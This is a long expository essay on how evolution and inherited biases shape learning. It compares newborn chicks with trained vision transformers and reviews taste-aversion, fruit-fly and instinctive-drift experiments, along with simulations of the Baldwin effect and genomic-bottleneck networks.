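Chicks clearly inherit preferences, but learning to recognise an object might also require inherited knowledge of how objects look. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University studies this by giving chicks and neural networks the same visual experience. Most of the comparisons use a two-week chick experiment. In the first week, each chick lived with one virtual object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second, it chose between that object and an unfamiliar one. The familiar object appeared from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new to the chick. The chicks recognised it even though, in most trials, the new view of it was less similar, point by point, to what they had seen in the first week than the unfamiliar object was.

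Machine learning systems, by contrast, often need thousands or millions of labelled images to recognise objects, as Lee, Pak and Wood (2021) point out in *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*. But the comparison is unfair if the chick and the network learn from different data. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) therefore built a copy of the chick's chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around it, and recorded 80,000 images from its point of view for each of the four versions of the experiment.

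They used these images to train vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate. Unlike convolutional networks, vision transformers have very few built-in assumptions about how images are organised. The training used no labels and adjusted the weights so that images less than a third of a second apart produced similar internal descriptions and other images produced different ones. Like the chicks that saw rapidly alternating stimuli, the networks learned to group views that appeared close together in time.

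After training, the networks matched or outperformed the chicks at telling the two objects apart from new angles. Among the transformers trained with this rule, only the smallest did noticeably worse. A second kind of transformer, which learned by filling in hidden parts of image sequences, scored lower but still matched the chicks. Untrained networks performed worst, so the ability came from training on the images and not from the design alone. Convolutional networks did about 7% better than the main type of transformer, perhaps because of their built-in structure.

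The result is good evidence that learning to recognise an object from new angles doesn't require inherited knowledge of objects, but weaker evidence that the networks learn as efficiently as chicks. At ten images a second, the 80,000 images equal little more than two hours of looking, but the networks went through them 100 times, making eight million presentations. Pandey and colleagues roughly estimate that a newborn animal processes about 430,000 images a day, so a chick would process about three million in the training week.

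Pandey and colleagues also gave the networks help that the chicks did not get. They added a final layer to each network and trained it on labelled images of both objects. The chicks received no labels and had never seen the second object before the test. In the main version, the labelled images covered 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. In a harder version, they covered only one, and the networks still did about as well as the chicks. When Pandey and colleagues removed the labels from the final stage too, a network still scored above chance.

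The networks in that study also couldn't move. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, gave 312 artificial agents virtual bodies and let them explore the chamber. The agents learned by reinforcement, and their only reward was for seeing something new or hard to predict. All the chicks had imprinted on their object, but only 37% of the agents developed a preference for theirs. From new angles, 87% of the chicks recognised the object, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, apparently because it looked more like the picture they had seen.

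The agents may have failed for simpler reasons than a lack of inherited visual knowledge. Their visual networks were very small, and similar networks had learned to recognise the objects in these chambers when they didn't also have to learn to move. Their reward may also have been unsuitable, because it favoured novelty, whereas a chick seeks out the object it knows. The contrast between the two studies suggests that a chick's advantage comes partly from its motivation. Generic learning can produce a good description of an object, but something else has to make the animal want to stay near it and seek out the views from which it learns.

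None of these studies tested whether a network favoured a face over a scrambled pattern before exposure to either. The networks' success at recognising objects therefore doesn't explain the chick's predispositions, which direct its first choices before it has any familiar objects to recognise.

### Learning before hatching

Newborn animals also seem to have some expectations about objects before they have the relevant experience. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) reared eight chicks for four days with one virtual object and nothing that could hide it. They then showed each chick two screens and moved the object behind one of them. In the first minute, all eight spent more time near the screen that hid the object. Seven also succeeded when a screen moved over the object and carried it away, so they never saw the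 object itself move. Four other chicks still expected the object to be behind the screen that hid it, even after days in a world where hidden objects always reappeared from behind the wrong screen.

Chicks' expectation that hidden objects continue to exist depends on some experience, although it looks innate. In earlier experiments, chicks reared with objects that visibly jumped from place to place did worse on tests of this expectation. Wood and colleagues suggest that it could begin as learning inside the egg. The waves of activity that cross the retina before the eyes open have clear edges and move smoothly, so the developing brain receives input that resembles moving objects before it sees any.

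Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, tested what a generic learner could learn from such input. They simulated retinal waves with settings based on recordings from chicks, then trained vision transformers on up to 160,000 of the resulting images, using the same rule that groups images close together in time. The networks developed three features of newborn visual systems that they had lacked before training: early layers responded to the angles of lines, later layers grouped objects by shape rather than colour, and each successive layer drew on a larger part of the image. None of these features developed when Pandey and colleagues scrambled the order of the images.

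The simulation by Pandey and colleagues shows that waves and a suitable learning rule are enough to produce the three features, but not that a chick's brain gets them this way. Their conclusion that genes need not have a central role in organising the visual system therefore goes further than the experiment. Evidence for the features themselves comes largely from cats, monkeys and humans. Genes also have to build the retina that produces the waves and the brain that learns from them. But they would not have to specify each connection, which would ease the genomic bottleneck and fit the earlier suggestion that this stage of development is literally pre-training. The study tested the trained networks on pictures of objects but did not train them further on such pictures, so it doesn't show whether learning from the waves makes later learning faster.

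## Experiments on what evolved structure keeps animals from learning

Chicks reared with a yellow circle were slow to prefer it, but a few more days with the same circle overcame their bias. Some inherited biases are much harder to overcome. An animal can perform an action, experience the result and still not connect the two. This differs from never encountering the result, because the animal already has the evidence it needs.

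Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, compares evolution to a pre-trained model and adds that evolution also determines what an animal cannot learn. Researchers who train laboratory animals know this because they have to adapt each task to what the species does naturally. Adapting tasks this way probably makes inherited limits look rarer than they are, since few people publish experiments on tasks their animals couldn't learn.

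### Taste, sickness and shock

The psychologist John Garcia discovered the best-known inherited limit on learning by accident. In the 1950s he was studying low doses of radiation in rats. The doses had little effect, except that the rats drank less in the radiation chamber. They drank from plastic bottles there and from glass ones in their home cages, so Garcia suspected that the taste of the water was the cause. When he added saccharin, the rats in the chamber drank far less. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes this discovery and reviews the experiments that followed.

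Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested whether rats would connect sickness with any cue or mainly with taste. The rats licked a spout that gave sweetened water, and their licks also set off a light and a noise. Radiation or a lithium injection then made some rats sick, while others got an electric shock to the feet. After several trials, the experimenters tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The sickened rats avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

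The reversal rules out two explanations. If rats just noticed tastes more than lights, both groups would have avoided the taste more. If sickness were just a harsher punishment than shock, the sick rats would have avoided both cues more strongly than the shocked rats did. How strongly the rats avoided a cue depended on which punishment it was paired with.

Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. Some reviewers thought the experiment had too many treatments, and others too few. Garcia and his colleagues then repeated it with food pellets, using their size and taste as the cues. Rats that were shocked learned to avoid pellets by size but not taste, while rats that were made sick learned to avoid them by taste but not size.

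Neither experiment had a control group, so nobody knew how the rats would have responded to the cues without punishment. Domjan and Wilson added a control group in 1972 by injecting some rats with harmless salt water. They also presented the cues without requiring the rats to do anything, and the pattern remained.

Critics also objected that sickness might make a rat wary of new tastes for a while, and shock might make it wary of lights and sounds, without the rat connecting any cue with any punishment. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but are brief. Shock made rats wary of a new light or noise when it came immediately before the test, but not five minutes before. Lithium made them wary of a new taste after 35 minutes but not after six hours.

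Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment that these effects couldn't distort. Each rat had a single training trial, in which it licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or a sweet taste, and then received lithium, a shock or salt water. The next day, the rats that had received lithium got a shock and the shocked rats got lithium, so both groups had experienced shock and sickness. Four days later, each rat could drink from a spout that produced its cue or from one with plain water. Rats almost completely avoided a light that had preceded shock or a taste that had preceded sickness. They showed no sign of having learned the other two pairings.

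An adult rat might have acquired this bias from experience, since every meal links a taste with a feeling in its gut. Domjan and other colleagues therefore tested pups five days old and then one day old. Pups that young can't yet see or hear, so the experimenters used the feel of smooth cardboard instead of a light. Shock made the pups avoid the cardboard but not the taste, and sickness did the opposite. If rats do learn the bias, they would have to learn it in the womb.

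Rats are altricial, yet they have this bias on their first day. Adult rats can connect a taste with sickness that begins hours later, but one-day-old pups learned only if the injection came immediately after the taste, not 30 or 90 minutes later.

The bias also differs in kind from the chicks' preference for red, which their starting point alone could explain. A rat inherits a tendency to learn to avoid tastes, rather than lights, after being sick, and doesn't need to start with a dislike of saccharin. Evolution has set the learning rule here, one of the two possibilities in Grimmer's account of evolution as meta-learning. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities* similarly treats such biases as adjustments to a general learning mechanism.

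### Hard to learn or impossible to learn

The evidence does not establish that rats are unable to connect a light with sickness. Larsen and Hyde pointed out that many early experiments gave the rat a taste as well as an outside cue, and that the rat then treated the taste as the warning. Other experiments used features of the surroundings that were always present and so predicted nothing. Only limited evidence showed that rats failed to learn when the only warning was a light that appeared briefly while they drank. Domjan notes that other researchers have taught rats to avoid a taste by pairing it with shock, though under very different conditions.

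Miller and Domjan's experiment did make the light the only warning, but it gave each rat just one trial. One trial can't distinguish a rat that is unable to learn that light predicts sickness from one with a strong prior against it. Suppose a rat starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a new taste causes sickness and 1 to 9,999 that a light does, and that sickness always follows its true cause but follows anything else by coincidence a tenth of the time. Each pairing then multiplies the odds by ten. After one pairing, the rat is about 53% sure that the taste is to blame, but only 0.1% sure about the light. It would need five pairings to be more than 90% sure about the light.

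The numbers are invented, but a rat like this would show no learning after one trial and clear learning after five. It would be slow to unlearn its prior rather than permanently unable to link the cue to illness. The difference may hardly matter to a wild rat, which would have to survive five poisonings to learn the link. Garcia and Koelling gave their rats several trials, but the taste was always present as a rival explanation. Researchers have published about 3,000 reports on taste aversion, yet Domjan counts fewer than a dozen papers that compare all four combinations of cue and punishment, so the limits of this learning are less well studied than the experiment's fame suggests.

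### How selection prepares an animal to learn

In 1970 the psychologist Martin Seligman called such biases prepared learning. He proposed that every kind of learning falls on a continuum of preparedness, as *Ecological Learning Theory* recounts. Other animals have biases that suit their way of life. Versace and Vallortigara mention foraging birds that tend to go somewhere else after finding food. This makes sense for a bird that drinks nectar, since it has just emptied the flower.

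The usual explanation is that selection favours a learning bias when a cue has been reliable for many generations. The ancestors of rats could tell from a food's taste, but not from lights, whether it would make them sick. But once a bias is known, it is easy to invent a past that would explain it. A University of Missouri–St. Louis news release (UMSL, 2014) remarked that nobody can really know how a behaviour evolved without a time machine. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens avoided this problem by controlling the evolutionary past of their fruit flies.

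Their theory begins with the question of when an animal should learn at all. Suppose a fly can lay its eggs in one of two places, and the same place is better in a fraction *b* of generations. A fly with an inherited preference for that place chooses correctly with probability *b*. Another fly tries both places and follows its experience, which is a correct guide with probability *q*. Learning is worthwhile only if

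*q* > *b*

If *b* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.7, the fly does better to ignore its experience. A fly that combined its prior with one such experience by the rules of probability would make the same choice, because the experience would be too weak to outweigh the prior. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) tested this idea by varying both quantities over 30 generations of flies. As predicted, the combination of the two determined whether learning evolved.

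The same calculation shows how a sensible bias becomes harmful. If the other place became better in every generation, a fly that had evolved to ignore its experience would still choose the old one, even after trying both. More experience of the same kind wouldn't help that fly, though selection could change its descendants.

In a second experiment, published in 2014, Dunlap and Stephens tested which cues flies evolve to learn about. They paired an unpleasant taste with odours and colours, and controlled how reliably each kind of cue predicted it. They combined every level of reliability for odour with every level for colour. After 40 generations, flies that evolved with reliable odours learned better about odours than colours, and flies that evolved with reliable colours did the reverse.

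A calculation shows how a bias could spread so quickly. Suppose flies that follow odours choose correctly 90% of the time, flies that follow colours do so 50% of the time, and only the eggs of flies that choose correctly survive. The odour-followers leave 1.8 times as many offspring per generation. After ten generations, the ratio of odour-followers to colour-followers has grown by a factor of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Selection in nature is usually much weaker, so the same change would take longer.

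The fly experiment is good evidence for the theory because the researchers predicted in advance which populations would evolve which bias. It can't show that rats acquired their bias in the same way. Dunlap and Stephens (2016) add in a later review, *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, that the frequency of events matters as well as their reliability, so a cue may perfectly predict an event that is too rare to affect selection much.

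A useful test would count how many lessons the evolved flies need to learn about the cue their ancestors could ignore. But the laboratory lost its evolved populations when it shut down during the pandemic, according to Cognition on the Wing's *Experimental Evolution of Cognition*. Anyone running this test would have to evolve new populations.

The hoverfly *Eristalis tenax* extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it sees yellow, the colour of much pollen. *Limitations of learning in the proboscis reflex* describes experiments that rewarded flies for responding to blue and punished them for responding to yellow. The flies did not learn to extend the proboscis towards blue, even if they had eaten only blue food for their first four days. This is a clear failure to link the colour with food, because the flies had experienced the two together many times. It resembles what Sloman and Chappell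 called over-commitment, though it concerns only a single reflex.

### When instinct replaces a trained action

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, trained animals for shows and advertisements by rewarding them with food for the desired actions. This usually worked at first, but *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes what later went wrong.

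The Brelands taught a raccoon to pick up coins and put them in a metal box for food. It could do this with one coin, though it was reluctant to let go. With two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, but over weeks or months they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to carry four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough food in a day. The Brelands made it hungrier, thinking it might not be hungry enough, and the problem got worse.

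The Brelands called this instinctive drift. Raccoons rub their food and pigs root for theirs, so the animals were treating the coins as their species treats food. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) compared the process to Pavlov's experiments, in which a signal that regularly comes before food begins to produce responses suited to food. JoVE's *Instinctive Drift* explains the raccoon's behaviour the same way. On this explanation, the animal's learning causes the trouble, because the more firmly it connects the coin with food, the more it handles the coin like food and the longer it waits to eat.

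Instinctive drift looks a little like slow unlearning in reverse, because the animals learned the correct behaviour first and an inherited behaviour then replaced it. They had performed the right action and received food for it, so this was not a case of non-discovery. Nor was it a failure to link, since they had learned the task.

The Brelands' evidence comes from observations made in their business, without control groups, and Domjan notes that no study before 1966 had the convincing reversal of Garcia and Koelling's design. However, the same problem appeared in one pig after another, and the decline followed a characteristic pattern, according to teaching notes from St. Bonaventure University. In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian Breland recalled that Skinner at first thought the couple were abandoning his approach.

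Fear may keep an animal from discovering that an action would help it. The psychologist Robert Bolles argued in 1970 that a wild animal that had to learn by trial and error how to escape a predator would probably die before it learned, so it must have built-in defence reactions, such as freezing and running away in rats. Rats quickly learn to run from one place to another to avoid a shock, but they often have great difficulty learning to press a lever to avoid one. Bolles proposed that a frightened rat does little except perform these built-in reactions, so it rarely presses the lever and rarely finds out that pressing prevents the shock.

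To confirm this for a particular rat, an experimenter would have to count its early lever presses. A rat that pressed several times, avoided the shock and still didn't learn would instead have failed to link the action with its result.

### When the world changes

An inherited response can also go wrong when an animal meets something its ancestors never did. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, and the parent then feeds them. Around 1950, the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands near its tip than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus because it triggers a stronger inherited response than the natural object does.

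The chicks evidently inherit a response to a few features, such as redness and contrast, rather than an accurate picture of their parent. The rod exaggerates these features. Selection would not have corrected this response, because wild chicks never met anything like the rod. The experiment measured what chicks preferred at first, not what they could learn, so it doesn't show any of the failures described above. A chick that pecked at both rod and parent, and got food only from the parent, might just be slow to unlearn its preference.

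The consequences are more serious for young sea turtles. They usually hatch at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the low horizon, away from the dark shapes of dunes and plants. On a natural beach, this takes them to the sea. If street lamps or lit buildings stand behind the beach, many hatchlings crawl inland instead, where exhaustion, dehydration, predators or cars may kill them. Biologists call this an ecological trap, in which a cue that once led animals to a good option now leads them to a bad one.

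A turtle that dies on the road has never tried crawling the other way, so this is a case of non-discovery in which the first attempt is fatal. The weak biases that protect chicks from a lasting mistake would be less useful to a turtle, because a hatchling that tried several directions on a dark beach would spend longer exposed to crabs and birds. People can help without changing the turtle, by switching off the lamps or shielding them from the beach.

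Mayflies sometimes lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs dry out, and individual learning could not correct this mistake. They recognise water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, whose waves vibrate mostly from side to side, and dry asphalt can polarise light in the same way. In field experiments published in 1998, György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics found that shiny black plastic sheets, which polarise light strongly, also attracted mayflies, while shiny white ones did not.

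An adult mayfly typically lives for a few days at most, so a female dies before she can find out whether eggs laid on a road do worse than eggs laid in a stream. Only selection can correct the mistake of laying on roads, and only if some mayflies inherit a tendency to avoid them. Dunlap's flies took 40 generations to evolve their learning biases under conditions designed to produce them. For a mayfly species with one generation a year, that would take 40 years.

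## Computer simulations of evolution followed by learning

Biologists rarely have time to watch selection correct an inherited mistake like the mayflies'. But a programmer can simulate thousands of generations on a laptop, choose exactly what offspring inherit, and measure how fast the newborns learn.

### How learning can guide evolution

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, the computer scientists Hinton and Nowlan (1987) imagined an organism whose brain has 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations is useful. An organism with 19 of the 20 connections right has no more offspring than one with none right, so selection can't improve the brain step by step, and evolution has to find the whole combination by chance.

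Hinton and Nowlan then let the organisms learn. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 sets the connection correctly, a 0 sets it incorrectly, and a ? leaves it to a switch. The organism learns in the crudest possible way, by setting all its switches at random again and again until it finds the good combination, which it then keeps. In the simulation, 1,000 organisms get up to 1,000 guesses each. An organism that succeeds on guess *g* has a fitness of

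1 + 19 × (1 − *g*/1,000)

while one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. An organism with 20 correct genes doesn't need to guess and has a fitness of 20. Fitness sets how likely an organism is to become a parent. Its offspring inherit its genes, including the ?s, but not the switch settings it found.

| Connections left to learning | Average guesses needed | Chance of success within 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
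|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | almost 100% | 19.9 |
| 5 | 32 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 20 | about a million | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| Any number, if one other gene is wrong | no number is enough | 0% | 1 |

Without learning, fitness in the table would be 20 in the first row and 1 in every other row. With learning, fitness rises gradually, because each ? that becomes a 1 halves the average number of guesses. Selection can therefore favour organisms that are only partly right.

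At the start, a quarter of the genes are 1s, a quarter are 0s and half are ?s. About three organisms in the first 1,000 have no 0s. They typically have 13 ?s and a one in nine chance of finding the good combination. The few that succeed early leave many more offspring than the rest. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the 0s have disappeared by about the twentieth generation, leaving roughly 55% 1s and 45% ?s.

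This influence of learning on evolution is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Turney points out in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* that two others had the same idea that year, one of them C. Lloyd Morgan, who also described the first pecks of chicks. In the effect's first stage, the ability to learn spreads because it makes an incomplete set of genes useful. In the second, because learning takes time and can go wrong, selection favours genes that produce the learned behaviour from birth.

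The second part is much weaker in the simulation. An organism that still has to learn two connections is only 0.4% less fit than one born with all 20, so selection between them is weak. In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue that the original simulation therefore showed only that selection favours learners. They ran it until every organism had the same genes. The fully innate solution took over in about 17% of runs, after an average of about 2,000 generations. They estimate that without learning it would take over in about one in ten million runs.

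Making learning easier didn't always help the innate solution evolve. It was most likely to take over when organisms had about 256 guesses rather than 1,000. With too few guesses, hardly any organism succeeds, and with too many, a ? barely lowers an organism's fitness. In a 1991 experiment that evolved the starting weights of a digit-reading network, evolution also slowed when the networks got too much or too little training. If the same is true of animals, skills that the young can learn quickly and safely may stay learned, rather than become innate, for a very long time.

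How much evolution needs learning also depends on the genes in the starting population. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, removed learning and gave each gene a 50% chance of starting out correct. The population still solved the problem in 14 of 100 runs, in fewer than 150 generations. A perfect organism has 20 times the usual chance of becoming a parent and passes on the complete set of correct genes in about one mating in 19, so it leaves slightly more than one perfect offspring on average. A good combination can therefore spread, contrary to Hinton and Nowlan's argument that mating would break it up too quickly.

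Hinton and Nowlan said that the effect matters only where the evolutionary search would be hard without it. Fontanari and Santos doubt that nature contains structures that are useless until complete. The simulation shows that learning can help evolution solve such a problem, but not how often such problems have arisen.

The three forms of gene also illustrate the difference between good and bad priors. A 1 is a strong, correct prior that halves the search. A 0 is a restriction bias that rules out the good combination, however many guesses the organism makes. A ? leaves both settings possible. If the good combination changed at one position after the twentieth generation, the roughly 45% of organisms with a ? there could still learn the new combination, but those with a 1 could not. If the Baldwin effect had already replaced every ? with a 1, no organism could learn it, and neither could any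 descendant, because the model has no mutation.

### Squeezing a trained network through a small genome

Hinton and Nowlan gave every connection its own gene, but a genome is too small to do that for a large brain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network can still inherit useful abilities when the genome is far smaller than the network it builds.

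One neural network serves as the brain and a much smaller one as the genome. Every neuron in the brain has a label, a string of 1s and 0s that represents the molecules on its surface. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Applying it to every pair of neurons builds the whole brain. Since the genome network has too few weights to store each connection separately, it has to encode general wiring rules.

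Each generation begins with a brain that the genome network has built. Shuvaev and colleagues train this brain briefly on the task, then train the genome network to reproduce the brain's new weights as closely as it can. The genome network's imperfect copy becomes the next generation's brain. After 500 generations, they test a newly built brain before training it.

For the handwritten digit task, the brain has 636,010 adjustable numbers and the genome has 1,973, a 322-fold compression. The newborn brain recognised 94% of the digits, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% for full training. Even at 1,038-fold compression, the newborn brain recognised 79%.

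The second test, CIFAR-10, is harder. It consists of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, such as aeroplanes, cats and cars. With 92-fold compression, the newborn brain scored 76%, compared with 10% for random weights and 89% after full training. From 76% on, however, it improved no faster than a network that had been trained to 76% from random weights. When Shuvaev and colleagues shifted its learning curve along the time axis, the curve matched the other network's. The inherited weights saved only the training time needed to reach 76%.

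Shuvaev and colleagues also tested whether an inherited skill helps with a different task. A network that inherited the ability to recognise digits learned to recognise clothes, in the Fashion-MNIST dataset, slightly more slowly than a network that started with random weights. They suggest that it first had to unlearn the digits.

A network built from a genome for CIFAR-10 needed about one pass through the training data (one epoch) on photographs of house numbers, while a randomly initialized network needed about 20. The genome worked as well as copying all the trained weights directly, although it held 92 times fewer numbers.

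The benefit came from the early layers of the network, which respond to simple features of an image. When Shuvaev and colleagues built only the first layer from the genome and left the rest random, the network took 3.2 epochs to get half the house numbers right. With a direct copy of the trained first layer, it took 4.8 epochs. But when they built only the last two layers from the genome, the network learned more slowly than from a fully random start. The last layers are specialised for distinguishing objects such as cats and aeroplanes, which doesn't help with reading numbers.

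The network received the correct label for every image in these tests, whatever it guessed. A bad starting point could therefore slow the network down while it unlearned its errors, but could not stop it from discovering the right answers, and the delays were modest. The pattern fits the chicks' inherited preferences, which are also for broad features.

### The cheetah that ran normally

Shuvaev and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional simulated animal with six motorised joints, for a task in which the learner has to gather its own data. It gets reward for moving forward and loses a little for using force. With random weights, it flails on the spot. After several thousand attempts, it sometimes runs normally, but more often it tumbles along on its head or flips over and glides on its back. These odd gaits can earn about as much reward as running.

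Simulated cheetahs whose brains were built from a genome 4.9 times smaller than the brain itself ran well on their first attempt, and always in the normal way. Shuvaev and colleagues think compression discourages solutions that depend on many finely adjusted weights.

They then made gravity 50% stronger. The compressed cheetahs ran badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts. Cheetahs that started with a full copy of trained weights took much longer. Their tumbling and gliding didn't work well under stronger gravity, so they had to unlearn these movements before they could learn to run.

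Narrowing the search helped here because the compressed cheetahs never wasted time on gaits that would fail when conditions changed. However, the odd gaits earned similar rewards in the original world, so the cheetahs lost nothing by avoiding them. If gliding had been twice as fast as running, the same bias would have kept the cheetahs from discovering it, and an observer who saw them run smoothly at birth would have had no reason to suspect that they were missing a faster gait.

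The main comparison is based on four training runs. Even if a third of compressed cheetahs developed odd gaits, there would be about a 20% chance that all four ran normally. "Only normal gaits" could therefore mean that most compressed cheetahs run normally, but not all.

Evolution also differs from this procedure, in which the genome network learns directly from the trained brain, so each generation inherits what the last one learned. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, and Shuvaev and colleagues say that it is biologically unrealistic. They used it because it is fast, and argue that its overall result resembles that of natural selection. Hinton and Nowlan had explained that real organisms would struggle to pass on learned skills this way because they would have to work out which genetic changes would make their offspring's brains develop those skills. The simulation uses an algorithm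 to calculate the changes.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a small network to generate the links between repeated modules of a larger one, which had to remember up to 40 digits. This took far fewer trained parameters than training the links directly, and the generator hardly had to grow as the task got harder. With small modules, the resulting networks also coped better with random damage. But the damage was the same absolute size in every network, which may have favoured those with large weights.

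*Double-Scoring* (2026) proposes evolving a rule for drawing random weights, rather than the weights themselves. A newborn would then start with a random network that is likely to contain a useful smaller one, and would need only a brief search to find it. The proposal's model case is a hoofed animal that walks soon after birth. If the method worked, it would offer an account of the foal in which the genome makes a walking circuit easy to find, rather than storing a finished circuit or a general learner.

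### Inheriting ease of learning

In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018) compared different kinds of inheritance using a similar cheetah. In the Lamarckian version, offspring inherited the weights their parent had after learning. In the Baldwinian version, they inherited the weights their parent was born with. A third group evolved but did not learn. All offspring also received small random changes. Each cheetah lived through ten episodes of 30 simulated seconds, and its fitness was its total reward, so fast learners had an advantage.

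In one task, the cheetah had to run forwards in one episode and backwards in the next. The Lamarckian cheetahs became stuck and could only run backwards, while the Baldwinian ones learned the right direction within each episode. In another task, the target speed rose in small steps from one episode to the next. The Lamarckian cheetahs did best at this because they kept what they had learned, and the last speed was a good starting point for the next. Fernando and colleagues conclude that inheriting a skill works better when tasks are alike, and inheriting ease of learning works better when they are varied or change quickly. The first task had only five evolutionary runs across all three groups, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

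The stuck cheetahs seem not to have discovered forward running, but a simpler explanation is that they may have learned too slowly. Fernando and colleagues also let the learning rate evolve, which sets how far each experience changes the weights. In the Baldwinian cheetahs it rose to between 500 and 1,000 times the rate in the Lamarckian ones. An animal that hardly changes in response to experience will stay stuck whatever it tries. Telling the two explanations apart would require counting how often the backward runners moved forwards and got a reward for it.

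Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, looked more closely at newborn networks that inherit only their parents' untrained weights. In their method, evolutionary conditioning, every network in each generation trains briefly on the task, and the networks that do best afterwards become parents. Their offspring receive the weights the parents had before training, plus a little random noise.

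The first task was to keep a pole upright on a moving platform. After 2,000 generations, the newborn networks kept it up for about 5 time steps on average, no better than untrained networks, which managed about 7. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached the maximum of 1,000. Still, given the same pole position, the newborn networks chose the same direction as the trained networks more often than chance would predict.

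In the second task, networks learned which attributes belong to which things, for example that a canary can fly and sing. The newborns had no skill at this, and their errors stayed level or grew over 4,000 generations. But when Midler and Pan Vazquez then trained these networks fully, they learned the task in 148 epochs, compared with 1,597 for networks without the evolutionary history. This is almost the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result, where the newborns had the skill but learned at the usual rate.

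With 100 networks in each of 4,000 generations, and 100 epochs of training for each network, evolution used about 40 million epochs to save each later learner 1,449. This reduces total training only if at least 27,000 or so later learners benefit. Species can easily have that many members, but a newborn's fast learning is not evidence that the whole process, including evolution, was efficient.

eLife published *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* in 2026 with two critical reviews. The first reviewer objected that offspring inherit every weight precisely, a level of detail that a genome could hardly encode, and that evolution should prepare a brain for a range of tasks instead of one. This reviewer also asked how much of the benefit comes from selection, and suggested a comparison with networks that go through repeated rounds of brief training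 and noise without selection.

The second reviewer said the method was not new. Fernando and colleagues had already evolved starting weights in much the same way. Midler and Pan Vazquez had described earlier work, including Hinton and Nowlan's, as passing on learned weights, but Hinton and Nowlan's organisms inherit only their genes. The reviewer also suspected the results depend heavily on the settings. Each network had 100 epochs of training before selection, and the final networks needed 148 to master the task, so a slightly longer training period might have produced very different results. eLife published the preprint unrevised and without a reply to the reviews.

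The question about selection is probably the most serious. In the second task, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01 per generation. Over 4,000 generations without any selection, these random steps would add up to a standard deviation of

0.01 × √4,000 ≈ 0.63

whereas the original weights all lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Networks with very small weights often learn slowly at first, so larger weights might speed up training even if evolution had selected nothing useful. Shuvaev and colleagues found something similar with digits. When they shuffled the weights of a newborn brain, it scored no better than chance but still learned much faster than a network with ordinary random weights. A fair test of evolutionary conditioning would choose the parents at random, keep the noise, and see how much of the saving remained.

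The timing of selection may explain why one simulation produces innate skill and another produces ease of learning. Midler and Pan Vazquez scored their networks only after training, so a newborn's mistakes did not lower its score. Hinton and Nowlan rewarded organisms that succeeded early, which gave innate connections at least a small advantage. In nature, failures throughout life reduce fitness, as in Grimmer's derivation, so selection should favour ease of learning without innate skill mainly where parents protect the young while they learn.

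### Training a prior and pre-training

Developers can produce the same contrast without simulating evolution. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) distinguishes pre-training from what it calls prior-training. In pre-training, a network learns information that gives it a head start on a later task, while in prior-training it practises learning and gains a bias that helps it learn new tasks.

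McCoy and Griffiths wanted a network with a bias toward languages with short descriptions, so they defined a probability distribution over simple artificial languages to express this bias. One such language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They used MAML, the meta-learning method that scores a learner at the end of its training, to train a network on languages drawn from this distribution. For each language, they made a temporary copy of the network, trained the copy on some sentences and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network so that its next copy would learn that language better.

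This is close to Baldwinian inheritance. The original network keeps nothing that a copy has learned, and changes only in ways that would have made the copy's learning more successful. However, an algorithm calculates those changes, whereas evolution depends on useful mutations arising by chance.

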